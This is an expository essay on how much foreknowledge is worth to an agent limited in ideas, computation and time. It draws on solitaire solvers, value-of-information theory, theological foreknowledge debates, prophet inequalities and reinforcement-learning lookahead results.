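# The limits of foresight for a bounded agent: how imagination, intelligence and time cap the value of seeing the future

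## What does it mean for a bounded agent to see the future?

Foresight is knowing, before acting, what will happen, or what would happen if one carried out a given plan. A bounded agent is a decision maker that has limited ideas, computing power and time, as every person, firm and machine does. Working out how much foresight is worth to such an agent requires decision theory, the theory of computation and psychology. A card game helps show why the answer isn't obvious.

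In Klondike, the solitaire that comes with Microsoft Windows, the player deals 28 cards, 21 of them face down, into seven stacks, keeps the other 24 in a pile, and tries to get the whole pack into four suits in order. Some serious players prefer a version called thoughtful solitaire, in which they know the place of every card from the start. Nothing random happens after the deal, so they can foresee everything the game will turn up. *Solitaire*, by Yan, Diaconis and colleagues, reports on one such player, a former president of the American Mathematical Society who had studied the game for years. He spent about 20 minutes on each of 2,000 games and won 36.6%.

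Bad deals explain only a minority of the mathematician's losses. Blake and Gent (2026), in *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games*, ran a search program on a large sample of random deals and found that a player who knows all the cards can win 81.945% of them, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. Out of every hundred deals, about 18 were unwinnable, he won about 37, and he lost about 45 that he could have won had he known all the cards.

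Yan and colleagues then wrote a program to play the same game with the same view of the cards. It starts from a rule of thumb that scores each legal move, using the hidden cards only when the move concerns a King. They added "rollouts", in which the program simulates each legal move before choosing one and plays out the rest of the game by the rule of thumb. If a simulated game ends in a win, the program makes the move that began it. A second round of rollouts uses this improved player in the simulated games, a third uses the player that results from the second, and so on. The computing time grows steeply with each round.

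| Player (all cards visible) | Games won | Average time per game |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 36.6% | 20 minutes |
| Rule of thumb | 13.05% | 0.021 seconds |
| 1 round of rollouts | 31.20% | 0.67 seconds |
| 2 rounds | 47.60% | 7.13 seconds |
| 3 rounds | 56.83% | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 4 rounds | 60.51% | 18 minutes 7 seconds |
| 5 rounds | 70.20% | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The last figure comes from only 200 games and could be off by eight points, but the trend is clear. Every player in the table has the same foresight, yet win rates range from 13% to 70% depending on how much the player searches. Cleverer searching also helps. *Searching Solitaire in Real Time* (Bjarnason, Tadepalli and Fern) describes a later solver that settles more than 80% of these deals in under four seconds each.

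Programs that can't see the hidden cards do surprisingly well. *Lower Bounding Klondike Solitaire with Monte-Carlo Planning* reports a program that wins over 35% of ordinary Klondike games, about the mathematician's rate. *Playing Klondike Solitaire variants with stochastic simulations* (Milas, 2025) reports one that won 32.2% with five seconds to compute each move and 44.4% with fifty. This comparison doesn't measure the value of the mathematician's foresight, since he would presumably have won far fewer games with the cards face down. But it shows that a player who sees every card can still win less often than one who sees fewer cards but computes more.

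According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the "economic man" of traditional economic theory has complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which option is best. Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for his proposal to replace economic man with an agent whose information and computing capacity resemble those of real organisms. In most of Simon's own models, the agent "satisfices", which means it deliberates until it finds an option that is good enough and then stops.

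Those are three separate advantages. If an agent received only foresight, what would limit it, and how much better would it do than a similar agent that has to plan under uncertainty?

### Three kinds of foresight

"Seeing the future" can mean several things, and they leave the agent with very different amounts of work.

The most modest kind is *foresight of circumstances*, which means knowing the conditions one will face that one's own choice doesn't change, such as tomorrow's weather or the order of the cards. Someone who knows that it will rain at noon still has to think of possible responses, work out how each would turn out in the rain, pick one and do it. The mathematician had this kind of foresight. The order of the cards and the rules of the game together fixed the result of any sequence of moves, but he had to trace the sequences himself.

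*Foresight of consequences* is the ability to ask what would happen if one carried out a given plan, and to get a true answer. The agent doesn't have to work out the consequences itself, but it must still come up with the plans, decide how many to ask about, and judge which of the foreseen results it likes best. Theologians have argued about a similar ability since the sixteenth century, when the Jesuit Luis de Molina attributed to God what philosophers call middle knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains it as knowledge, prior to any divine decision, of what every free creature would do in any given situation. It would cover, for instance, whether Aristotle would have started his school had he never studied under Plato, which one couldn't learn even from a complete list of actual events.

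The strangest kind is *foresight of the actual future*, including one's own acts. In *Agents with Exact Foreknowledge*, Doran (2003) gave it to simulated agents and defined it as direct and accurate, though possibly incomplete, awareness of a future that includes events involving the agent itself. There is a good argument that this foresight is useless when it is complete, even though it sounds like the most powerful of the three kinds.

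Hasker (2024) argues in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* that God couldn't use an infallible view of the whole future to decide what to do, and the argument also applies to a bounded agent. The view would already include the agent's own decision. The agent couldn't decide otherwise, because then the view would have been wrong, so however much it disliked what it saw, it would be "always already too late" to change it. An agent could consult only part of the future instead, but no decision can rest on a belief about an event that itself depends on that decision. Hasker takes an example from the philosopher Dean Zimmerman, in which God tests Adam and Eve at the same instant in distant parts of the garden, and uses foreknowledge of Adam's response to settle a detail of Eve's test. This works only if Adam's response doesn't depend on what God decides about Eve.

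Hasker thinks that even the repaired version fails, because a change made in one place disturbs air molecules everywhere, so very little of the future is independent of what one does now. Hunt, in *Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge*, holds that such objections do not make foreknowledge useless. For an agent with ordinary aims, Hunt's side looks stronger, at least over short periods. Hasker's argument concerns the exact details of events, but a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, which the umbrella will not affect. The part of the actual future that the agent can use then works just like foresight of circumstances.

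A view of one's own future also becomes useful once it is conditional. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents software agents that simulate both their surroundings and their own later behaviour to make better decisions now. Such an agent foresees where it will end up if it carries on as it is, and can then do something else, so this is a form of foresight of consequences.

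Chaos and missing data might make such knowledge impossible to obtain. Most of what follows sets that question aside and assumes the agent's foresight is accurate, to isolate the limits that remain.

### From foresight to a result

An agent that knows the future must take four steps to benefit from it. The agent has to think of a plan, check how it would turn out and compare it with others, choose one, and carry it out in time. Each step limits how much the agent can gain.

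An agent chooses from its *option set*, the plans it has thought of and is able to carry out. Its imagination limits this set, and even the best plan is useless if the agent never thinks of it. In notes since replaced by another essay, the blogger lydianottingham describes planning as a loop. To make an event more likely, you estimate its probability under your current plan, think of a better plan, and estimate again. You stop when you can't think of an improvement or run out of time. Perfect foresight of consequences would make every estimate exact, but it wouldn't give the agent any new plans.

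An agent's reasoning ability limits how much it can check and compare, as the mathematician's 45 lost games show. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related puzzle in 1967, when he asked what a person should do if they had to bet on a remote digit of π (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The digit is already fixed and follows from things the person knows. Under standard theory, the person should compute it before betting, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Foresight of circumstances does not help, because there is no future event to learn about.

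A deadline limits how good an agent's choice can be, because the agent has to stop deliberating while its chosen plan still works. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, gives the extreme case of a chess program that will pick the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The paper proposes judging an agent's program by how well it does on the machine the agent actually has, a standard it calls bounded optimality. *Computational Limits*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a more everyday example, that it is not much use to spend ten minutes working out what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago.

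Finally, an agent's ability limits which plans it can carry out. A villager who foresees an earthquake can't prevent it, and may not own a car to escape in. The same limit applies to the 18 in every hundred solitaire deals that no legal sequence of moves can win. A reader of lydianottingham's notes similarly pointed out that the loop of improving plans could go on forever without raising the probability of success above, say, 0.8.

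Foresight helps most at the second step, checking plans. Knowing the circumstances leaves fewer cases to check, and knowing a plan's consequences removes the need to check that plan. Early foresight also leaves more time before the deadline. It helps much less when the agent lacks ideas or means. Solitaire hides this because the rules list every legal move, there is no time limit, and every legal move is physically easy. The mathematician needed almost nothing but reasoning to win a winnable game. Outside card games, the other limits are often tighter.

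### Ordinary planning

To measure what foresight adds, we first need to know how well an agent does without it. Suppose a fisherman decides each morning whether to go fishing. If he goes out on a calm day, he brings home a catch worth 100. If he goes out in a storm, he earns nothing and damages his boat. If he stays ashore and mends nets, he earns 50 whatever the weather. The chance of a storm is 40% each day.

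The *expected value* of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For a single day, going out has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, which beats 50. In general, if a choice leads to results x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and u(x) measures how much the agent values the result x, its expected value is the sum of pᵢ × u(xᵢ) over all the results. Ordinary planning means choosing the plan with the largest expected value. The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so even perfect rationality in this sense doesn't require omniscience, as Russell and Subramanian point out.

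Most plans run over more than one step, and early choices change what is possible later. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model for this. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Give the fisherman two days and two states, boat sound and boat damaged, and say that a damaged boat costs him a day of repairs, on which he earns nothing. One solves the problem backwards. On the second day a sound boat is worth 60 to him and a damaged one 0. On the first day, therefore:

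- going out is worth 0.6 × (100 + 60) + 0.4 × (0 + 0) = 96;
- staying ashore is worth 50 + 60 = 110.

He should mend nets on the first day and fish on the second, even though fishing is the better choice for either day taken alone. With more days he would need a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state he might be in. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents explains that when an agent doesn't know what will happen, it can't just plan a fixed sequence of steps and has to plan how to react.

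If he knows the weather for both days in advance, he goes out on calm days and stays ashore on stormy ones. He then earns 200 if both days are calm (probability 0.36), 150 if one is (0.48) and 100 if neither is (0.16). That averages 160, compared with 110 for ordinary planning. Decision theorists call the difference of 50 the value of perfect information.

Foresight also lets him choose his whole sequence of actions on the first morning, and with two states he can work out the best sequence by hand. Thoughtful solitaire is also a Markov decision process from which foresight has removed all chance, but foresight doesn't reduce the number of states. The game has more than 52! states (about 8 × 10^67), too many for anyone to work backwards through.

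### Why full knowledge can leave the hard part undone

Some enormous problems can be solved with shortcuts, but for many others nobody has found one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example. Suppose you have the complete record of who is friends with whom on Facebook, and you want to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. If someone gives you 300 names, you can check them quickly, because there are only 44,850 pairs to look up. But no known method for finding such a group yourself is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try.

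Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for these problems. Whether a fast method for them exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the answer is no, and that even a proof of the opposite might not supply a method fast enough to use.

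NP-hardness describes the general problem as it grows, and many particular cases are easy. A planner may also settle for a decent answer instead of the best one, as Simon's satisficers do. Still, the Facebook searcher already has every relevant fact, and a perfect forecast of tomorrow's friendships would only give them a second network to search.

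## What is knowing the future worth to someone about to decide?

We can isolate the value of knowing the future with a problem simple enough for anyone to reason through correctly. Suppose someone organising a village fair can hold it outdoors or in a hall. Outdoors, the fair earns 100 if the day is dry and nothing if it is wet. In the hall, it earns 60 either way. The chance of a dry day is 0.7.

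Without a forecast, the outdoor fair has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70. This is more than the hall's 60, so the organiser would choose to hold the fair outdoors. With a perfect forecast, the organiser would hold it outdoors on dry days and in the hall on wet ones, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. The forecast is therefore worth 88 − 70 = 18.

The fisherman's extra 50 came from the same calculation. In general:

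Value of perfect information = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

Here, a is a plan, s is a state of the world (dry or wet), u(a, s) is the value to the agent of plan a in state s, and E is the expected value over the states. An agent with foresight learns the state before picking the best plan for it, so the maximum goes inside E, whereas an agent without foresight has to pick one plan for all the states, so the maximum goes outside. The probabilities matter even though the forecast is perfect, because the organiser has to judge what the forecast is worth before hearing it.

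Foresight is worth the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does, which gives a quicker way to reach 18. On dry days the forecast doesn't change what the organiser does. On wet days, which come 30% of the time, it raises the result from 0 to 60, so its value is 0.3 × 60 = 18.

### Why foresight can't hurt a lone planner

The value of perfect information is never negative for an agent that maximises expected value and does not interact with other agents. Whatever the agent learns, it can still carry out the plan it would have chosen without foresight and do exactly as well as before. It will switch only when it learns that another plan gives a better result. So it does at least as well in every state, and therefore at least as well on average.

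Knowing the future is worth nothing when the original plan is as good as any other in every state that might occur, because nothing the agent learns could give it a reason to switch. For example, if the hall burns down and the fair has to be outdoors, the organiser averages 70 with or without the forecast.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of this argument in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about a racehorse called Eclipse. A gambler can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that fact and many others. Ayer was attacking the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, which would make both figures equally correct. The puzzle is why, if so, anyone would rather bet on the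 figure based on more evidence.

Good argued that an agent can expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing as by choosing now. The observation may leave some uncertainty, and perfect information is the extreme case where it leaves none. If the agent observes first, it can pick the best plan for each possible result, whereas if it chooses now, it has to pick one plan for all of them. The expected value of observing first is therefore a sum of separate maxima, which is always at least as large as the maximum of the sums, the expected value of choosing now. Observing first is strictly better unless a single plan is best whatever the observation shows.

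Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, had already argued in 1931 that a bettor facing a series of gambles can expect at least as much gain with more information as with less. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, left a short proof among his papers, later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). If we plot the best expected value the organiser can get against the probability of a dry day, the line stays flat at 60 until the probability reaches 0.6, then climbs steadily to 100. Ramsey showed that such a curve bends upward. A perfect forecast moves the organiser from 0.7 to one end of the curve. A forecast of rain would cut the organiser's expected value from 70 to 60, but the average of the two ends, weighted by their probabilities, is 88, so the organiser can expect to gain from the forecast.

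In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and returns to the proof's assumptions. The information must be true and free, and getting it must not itself change how well the plans turn out. Someone about to read a detective novel should decline a free and accurate forecast of the ending, because knowing it makes reading the book worse. Other people can also break the result by reacting to what the agent knows, so the planner must be alone. These problems don't arise for the organiser, because expecting rain doesn't affect whether it falls.

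### Putting a price on it

Good's theorem gives the sign of foresight's value but not its size. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, had worked out how to calculate the size a year earlier in "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was unhappy with attempts to use Claude Shannon's theory of communication for this purpose, because Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information by that measure. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for what the news would mean for the person who got it.

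His example is a company bidding against several rivals for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company thinks the work is equally likely to cost it anything between 0 and 1, and that the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If it bids b, it wins with probability 1 − b/2 and, when it wins, makes an average profit of b − 1/2. Its expected profit is the product of the two, which is largest at b = 5/4, where it equals 27/96, or about 0.28.

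Howard then brings in a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the company's cost, the lowest rival bid, or both.

| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost, p | 1 + p/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just under it, if it exceeds 1/2; otherwise no bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under the rival bid, if that exceeds p; otherwise no bid | 56/96 | 29/96 |

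Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost, even though the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. The last two columns follow from how much each fact changes what the company does. Knowing its own cost moves its bid by at most a quarter either way. Knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract and, if so, bid the highest price that still wins.

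The value of two pieces of information together can also differ from the sum of their separate values. Knowing both figures is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 that the two are worth separately. A company that already knows the rival bid gains 2/96 from learning its own cost, twice what it would gain without knowing the bid, because it can then tell whether the contract is worth winning at that price. In other problems, the combined value is less than the sum. For example, two copies of the same weather forecast are worth no more than one.

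No one can buy perfect information, but its value sets a ceiling on what any survey, test or expert could be worth. The company in Howard's example therefore shouldn't pay its cost accountants more than 1/96 to pin down its costs. Howard compared perfect information to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that engineers use as a yardstick because no real engine can beat it. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville calls the perfect forecaster a "Cassandra machine" and recommends that engineers calculate its value, mainly because the calculation is so easy. It requires only the probabilities one already has, whereas valuing a real test also requires estimates of how often the test is wrong, which are hard to get and hard to defend.

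### More options can make foresight worth less

Having more options can make a forecast less valuable, even though losing the hall took its value from 18 to 0. Suppose the organiser can also hire a marquee, and a fair in the marquee earns 85 in any weather. Ordinary planning now earns 85. With a forecast, the organiser goes outdoors on dry days and uses the marquee on wet ones, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 85 = 95.5. The forecast is now worth 10.5, down from 18. The organiser earns more than before, with or without the forecast, but gains less from it because the marquee already does fairly well whatever happens.

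A riskier option does the opposite. An outdoor fireworks show that replaces the marquee, earning 120 if dry and losing 100 if wet, has an expected value of only 54. An organiser would therefore choose it only with a forecast, and then on every dry day.

| Options | Ordinary planning | With foresight | Value of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors only | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Outdoors, hall | 70 | 88 | 18 |
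| Outdoors, hall, marquee | 85 | 95.5 | 10.5 |
| Outdoors, hall, fireworks | 70 | 102 | 32 |

Decision theorists have mostly failed to find a general rule for what makes information more or less valuable. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, concluded that some features of an information source consistently raise or consistently lower its value, but that features of the decision and of the person deciding have no such consistent effect.

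The marquee's effect on the forecast's value depends on the chance of a dry day. If that chance is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the forecast is worth 6 without the marquee and 8.5 with it, so the extra option now makes foresight more valuable. The switch comes at a chance of 0.8. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* helps explain why by showing that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone torn between the available choices, and less the more strongly they already prefer one. With only the outdoor site and the hall, the organiser values the two equally when the chance of a dry day is 0.6, and the forecast is then worth 24, its highest value. At 0.9 the organiser strongly prefers the outdoor site, 90 to 60, and a forecast will rarely change the decision. Adding the marquee makes the choice close again, 90 to 85.

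*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) shows when adding a single option never makes information less valuable, whatever the agent believes beforehand and whatever the information is. This holds exactly when the new option is sometimes the best choice and takes over from only one of the existing options. In the paper's example, a doctor is treating an injured hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place, and can only put on a cast or do nothing. Surgery is worth it only if the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place, so it takes over from just one of those options, and the doctor has at least as much reason as before to find out what is wrong. Gentle exercises are a compromise that takes over some cases from both. A doctor who can't tell a sprain from a break can now prescribe exercises, and a small piece of evidence either way won't change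 the prescription.

The fireworks are like the surgery because they replace only the ordinary outdoor fair, and only when dry weather is very likely. The marquee is like the exercises. Whitmeyer also proves that, except in trivial cases, removing options can't make information more valuable for every initial belief. For example, removing the marquee makes the forecast more valuable to an organiser who thinks the chance of a dry day is 0.7, but less valuable to one who thinks it is 0.9.

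All of this assumes that the options are still available when the forecast arrives. In *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, Merkhofer (1977) examined how the value of information depends on the decision maker's remaining freedom to act. He pointed out that the value of perfect information with undiminished flexibility is an upper limit on what information can be worth. If the owner of the hall lets it to a wedding party on Thursday and the organiser has no other shelter, a perfect forecast that would have been worth 18 on Wednesday is worth 0 on Friday.

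### Knowing the weather and choosing it

An organiser who foresees rain still cannot stop it. Howard (1971), in *Proximal Decision Analysis*, distinguishes the clairvoyant, who reveals an uncertain fact, from a wizard, who lets the agent decide it. An organiser who could set the weather would make every day dry and earn 100 each time. That is 30 more than the 70 from ordinary planning, and foresight alone would add 18 of it. The other 12 comes from wet days, when an organiser with only a forecast can do no better than hold the fair in the hall for 60, while one with a wizard can hold it outdoors for 100.

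The value of control is the largest u(a, s) over all plans and states, minus the same planning baseline. Since the best state is at least as good as the average one, choosing the state is worth at least as much as knowing it. For the organiser who has no hall, foresight is worth nothing, but control is worth 30. With the marquee, control is worth only 15, because bad weather would do less damage.

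Howard works through a larger case in the full paper, which Howard and Matheson also reprint. An entrepreneur has to set a price for something like an airliner. At the best price, 24.1 million dollars, the entrepreneur can expect about 58 sales and a profit of 198 million. Both sales and production costs are uncertain. Foresight about sales is worth about 9.5 million, since the entrepreneur can charge more if demand will be strong. Foresight about a cost overrun is worth nothing, because the overrun in this model is the same at any price, so knowing about it wouldn't change the price. Howard remarks that such clairvoyance merely satisfies curiosity. Yet an entrepreneur as averse to risk as Howard assumes would pay 20 million for a wizard who removed the uncertainty about costs.

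Howard warns that "free clairvoyants can never be a bad deal, but free wizards can." A free wizard can be a bad deal if he fixes an uncertain quantity at its expected level instead of letting the agent choose the level. In the airliner case, profit rises a little faster when sales exceed expectations than it falls when they fall short. Uncertain sales therefore add 2.5 million to average profit, and foresight adds another 9.5 million by letting the entrepreneur adjust the price to demand. An entrepreneur who cares only about average profit, and who can foresee sales for free in time to set the price, would pay up to 12 million to stop the wizard from fixing sales at their expected level.

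### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains the expression "max over a" twice, and for a bounded agent both are trouble.

The formula takes the maximum only over plans the agent has listed. An organiser who never thinks of the hall has one option and gets nothing from the forecast, even if the hall is available. Thinking of the hall is also worth nothing without the forecast, because at a 0.7 chance of a dry day the organiser would hold the fair outdoors anyway. Together, the idea and the forecast are worth 18. The idea of hiring a marquee, by contrast, raises the organiser's earnings from 70 to 85 without a forecast. So an agent short of ideas may find that foresight does nothing for it, or that one good idea would provide most of the benefit it wanted from foresight. The formula can't show which, because it needs the list of plans to start with, and how people come up with plans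 is a question for psychology.

The agent must also find each maximum, and the formula leaves out the effort and time this takes. The omission is harmless with three sites and two kinds of weather. But under the formula, a player who sees every card in thoughtful solitaire would win every winnable deal, more than twice as many as the mathematician won. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* notes that, for large planning problems, even calculating the exact value of foresight is often prohibitive, and derives upper and lower estimates instead.

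The formula can also understate the value of foresight, because its baseline also assumes that the agent makes the best choice available, and a bounded agent may not. Suppose the organiser can't face weighing up the odds and books the hall every year to be safe, which earns 60. A perfect forecast would still bring 88, so it is worth 28 to this organiser, ten more than to one who plans well.

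## How far can foresight outdo good planning?

A perfect forecast raised the fair organiser's average earnings by about a quarter, and the fisherman's by almost half. In some problems, foresight can multiply an agent's earnings by a thousand. To see why the gain varies so much, we assume for now that the agent reasons perfectly, with or without foresight. A bounded agent with the same foresight and options can't earn more than this ideal agent.

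### The gambler and the prophet

Mathematicians have studied the question in a simple game. A gambler faces a row of closed boxes, each holding a prize. He knows how likely each possible prize is in each box, but he can't learn anything about one box by opening another. He opens the boxes in order, and after each one he must either take the prize and stop, or give it up for good and move on. A prophet who knows what is in every box takes the largest prize.

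Like the fisherman, the gambler can find his best strategy by working backwards. If he reaches the last box, he should take whatever is in it, as Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Distributional Analysis*. At any earlier box, he should take the prize if it is worth at least as much as he can expect to win by continuing.

In the late 1970s, Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved that a gambler who plays well wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet. This is the *prophet inequality*. Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a much simpler rule gives the gambler the same guarantee. He picks an amount t such that there is a 50% chance that at least one prize is larger than t, and takes the first prize larger than t.

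*Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof. A box's surplus is the amount by which its prize exceeds t, or zero if the prize is smaller than t. R is the sum of the average surpluses of all the boxes.

- The gambler takes a prize half the time, and each prize he takes is worth t plus its surplus. The t part averages t/2. As for the surplus, he reaches any given box unless an earlier prize was larger than t, so he reaches it at least half the time. The boxes are independent, so a box has the same average surplus whether or not he reaches it. He takes any prize with a surplus that he reaches, so the surpluses he collects average at least R/2.
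- The prophet's prize can't be larger than t plus the surpluses of all the boxes, so it averages at most t + R.

The gambler therefore averages at least (t + R)/2, and the prophet at most twice that.

No strategy can guarantee the gambler more than half of the prophet's average. Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally*, gives the standard example, which has two boxes. The first always holds 1, and the second holds 1/ε with probability ε and otherwise nothing. If ε is 1%, the second box holds 100 one time in a hundred. The gambler averages 1 whether he takes the first prize or waits for the second. The prophet takes the 100 when it is there and the 1 when it isn't, which averages 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. In general the prophet averages 2 − ε, so the ratio approaches two as the large prize gets larger and rarer.

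Even if the gambler doesn't know the probabilities, he can average at least half as much as the prophet. Wang proved that seeing one earlier draw from each box is enough, if he uses the largest of those draws as his threshold.

The prophet can also average nearly twice as much as the gambler when the difference between them is very small. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (2026) gives a new proof of Hill and Kertz's 1981 result that if no prize can be larger than 1, the prophet's average exceeds the gambler's by at most 1/4. Suppose the first box always holds x, and the second holds 1 with probability x and otherwise nothing. The gambler averages x and the prophet 2x − x². The ratio, 2 − x, is close to two only when x is tiny, and then both win almost nothing. The difference, x − x², is largest when x is 1/2, where the prophet averages 0.75 and the gambler 0.5.

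The factor of two also depends on the boxes being independent. Suppose the first prize is 1, and each later prize is equally likely to be double the one before or zero. Once a prize is zero, all the later ones are too. The gambler averages 1 however he plays, because continuing always has the same expected value as stopping. The prophet stops at the peak and, with n boxes, averages (n + 1)/2. With 19 boxes that is ten times the gambler's average, and the ratio grows without limit as boxes are added. An investor who knew when a bubble would burst would have the same kind of advantage.

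### Renting or buying

A factor of about two also turns up in a problem where the agent doesn't know the odds. Renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $10. A skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. With foresight, she would buy on the first day if she was going to ski for more than ten days, and otherwise rent. Without it, she can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. She then pays no more than she had to if she gives up within nine days, and $19 instead of $10 if she skis for longer. Computer scientists call this worst-case ratio between the results with and without foresight a *competitive ratio*.

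No other fixed day gives her a better guarantee. If she buys on day 5 and breaks her leg that evening, she has paid $14 for skiing that she could have had for $5. If she buys on day 20 and breaks her leg that evening, she has paid $29 instead of $10. She can do better by picking the day at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, which keeps her average cost to at most about 1.58 times what she would pay with foresight. An ordinary planner who knows how likely she is to ski for any number of days can choose the best day for those odds, and so does at least as well on average.

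### Knowing where to go, and when

The gambler and the skier decide only when to stop. *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (Merlis, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) studies agents that must also reach their rewards. The setting is a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps. Every agent knows how likely each move is to succeed and how likely each reward is. An ordinary planner learns an action's reward only after taking it. An agent with lookahead sees the actual rewards everywhere for the next L steps, including the current one, before it acts. The competitive ratio is the ordinary planner's average total reward divided by that of the agent with lookahead, under the reward probabilities that make this fraction smallest.

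Merlis and colleagues proved that the ratio is never below either 1/(SAH) or 1/((H − L + 1)A<sup>L</sup>), and they found environments that come close to these limits. With 10 states (S), 3 actions (A) and 20 steps (H), for example, seeing every reward in advance can multiply average earnings by at most 10 × 3 × 20 = 600. Seeing the rewards for the present step and the next one (L = 2) can multiply them by at most 19 × 3² = 171, and seeing only the present ones (L = 1) by at most 20 × 3 = 60.

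Foresight is most valuable when rewards are *long shots*, meaning very large and very rare. Suppose an agent can open one of ten doors. If each door hides a reward of 1, foresight is useless. If each door instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a reward of 1,000, an ordinary planner still averages 1, because it has to pick a door blindly. An agent with foresight opens a door with a reward whenever there is one, and averages almost 10. When rewards are this rare, two hardly ever turn up together, so the agent almost never has to give up one to get another.

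The environment that comes close to the worst case is a tree. The agent starts at the root, where it can wait before following the branches to a leaf. Suppose there are 16 leaves, each four steps from the root, and 100 moments at which the agent can set off. At any given moment, each leaf has a one-in-a-million chance of holding a reward of one million. An ordinary planner averages 1 whichever leaf it chooses and whenever it leaves, so it has no reason to wait. An agent that could foresee the rewards but had to leave at once would average about 16, because it could choose a leaf that will have a reward. If it could also wait, it would have 1,600 chances to find a reward instead of 16, and would average almost 1,600.

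To do this, the agent only needs to see far enough ahead to get down the tree, since it can wait at the root until it sees a reward.

Yet even the agent with foresight gets nothing about 998 times in 1,000, because usually no leaf yields a reward. Its huge average comes from the other two times. If an agent faces such a problem only once, foresight will almost certainly make no difference.

### Seeing one step ahead

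Foresight can be worth even more when it shows where an action leads instead of the reward it gives. Merlis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information*, describes a chain of states with a reward at the far end. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is. Each of the others moves it forward with probability 1/A and otherwise sends it to a dead end it can never leave. An agent with lookahead sees where every action would take it on the next step, but no further.

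Suppose an agent has ten actions, one of which is to stay put, and 40 steps in which to make 20 moves. An ordinary planner chooses each move blindly and has a one in ten chance of success each time, so its chance of reaching the end is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. An agent that sees one step ahead stays put until one of the nine risky actions is safe, and then takes it. If the actions succeed or fail independently, a safe one is available on about 61% of steps, so the agent reaches the end about 19 times in 20. The advantage grows exponentially with the length of the chain, because each extra move makes the planner's chance ten times smaller.

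This extreme result depends on mistakes being permanent. If a failed move left the agent where it was, an ordinary planner would need about 200 steps on average to make its 20 moves, compared with about 33 for the agent that sees one step ahead. Foresight would make the agent about six times faster, which is useful but far less than a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>.

### Why the gambler does so much better

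The gambler always does at least half as well as the prophet, while the ordinary planners in the tree and the chain earn almost nothing by comparison. One reason is that the gambler, unlike the planners, already has one step of lookahead, since he sees each prize before deciding whether to take it.

Consider 20 boxes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding 1,000. Someone who must choose a box without looking inside averages 1. The gambler, who looks in each box in turn and takes the 1,000 if he finds it, averages 19.8, and so does the prophet. In this example, seeing inside the current box raises the average nearly 20-fold, with no further gain from seeing inside the others.

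Most planners are more like the gambler than the person choosing blindly. Shoppers see prices before they buy, and drivers see the traffic at a junction before they turn. Using an agent that sees nothing until it has acted as the baseline therefore exaggerates how much foresight would add for them.

The other reason is that the gambler can reach every box just by turning down the earlier ones. In the tree, the agent has to choose a branch several steps before it can collect a reward, so seeing one step ahead doesn't help it choose. Merlis and colleagues found a similar problem on a square grid, where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. In the worst case, the gap between seeing one step ahead and seeing everything grows in proportion to the length of the walk, whereas in the gambler's game it never exceeds a factor of two.

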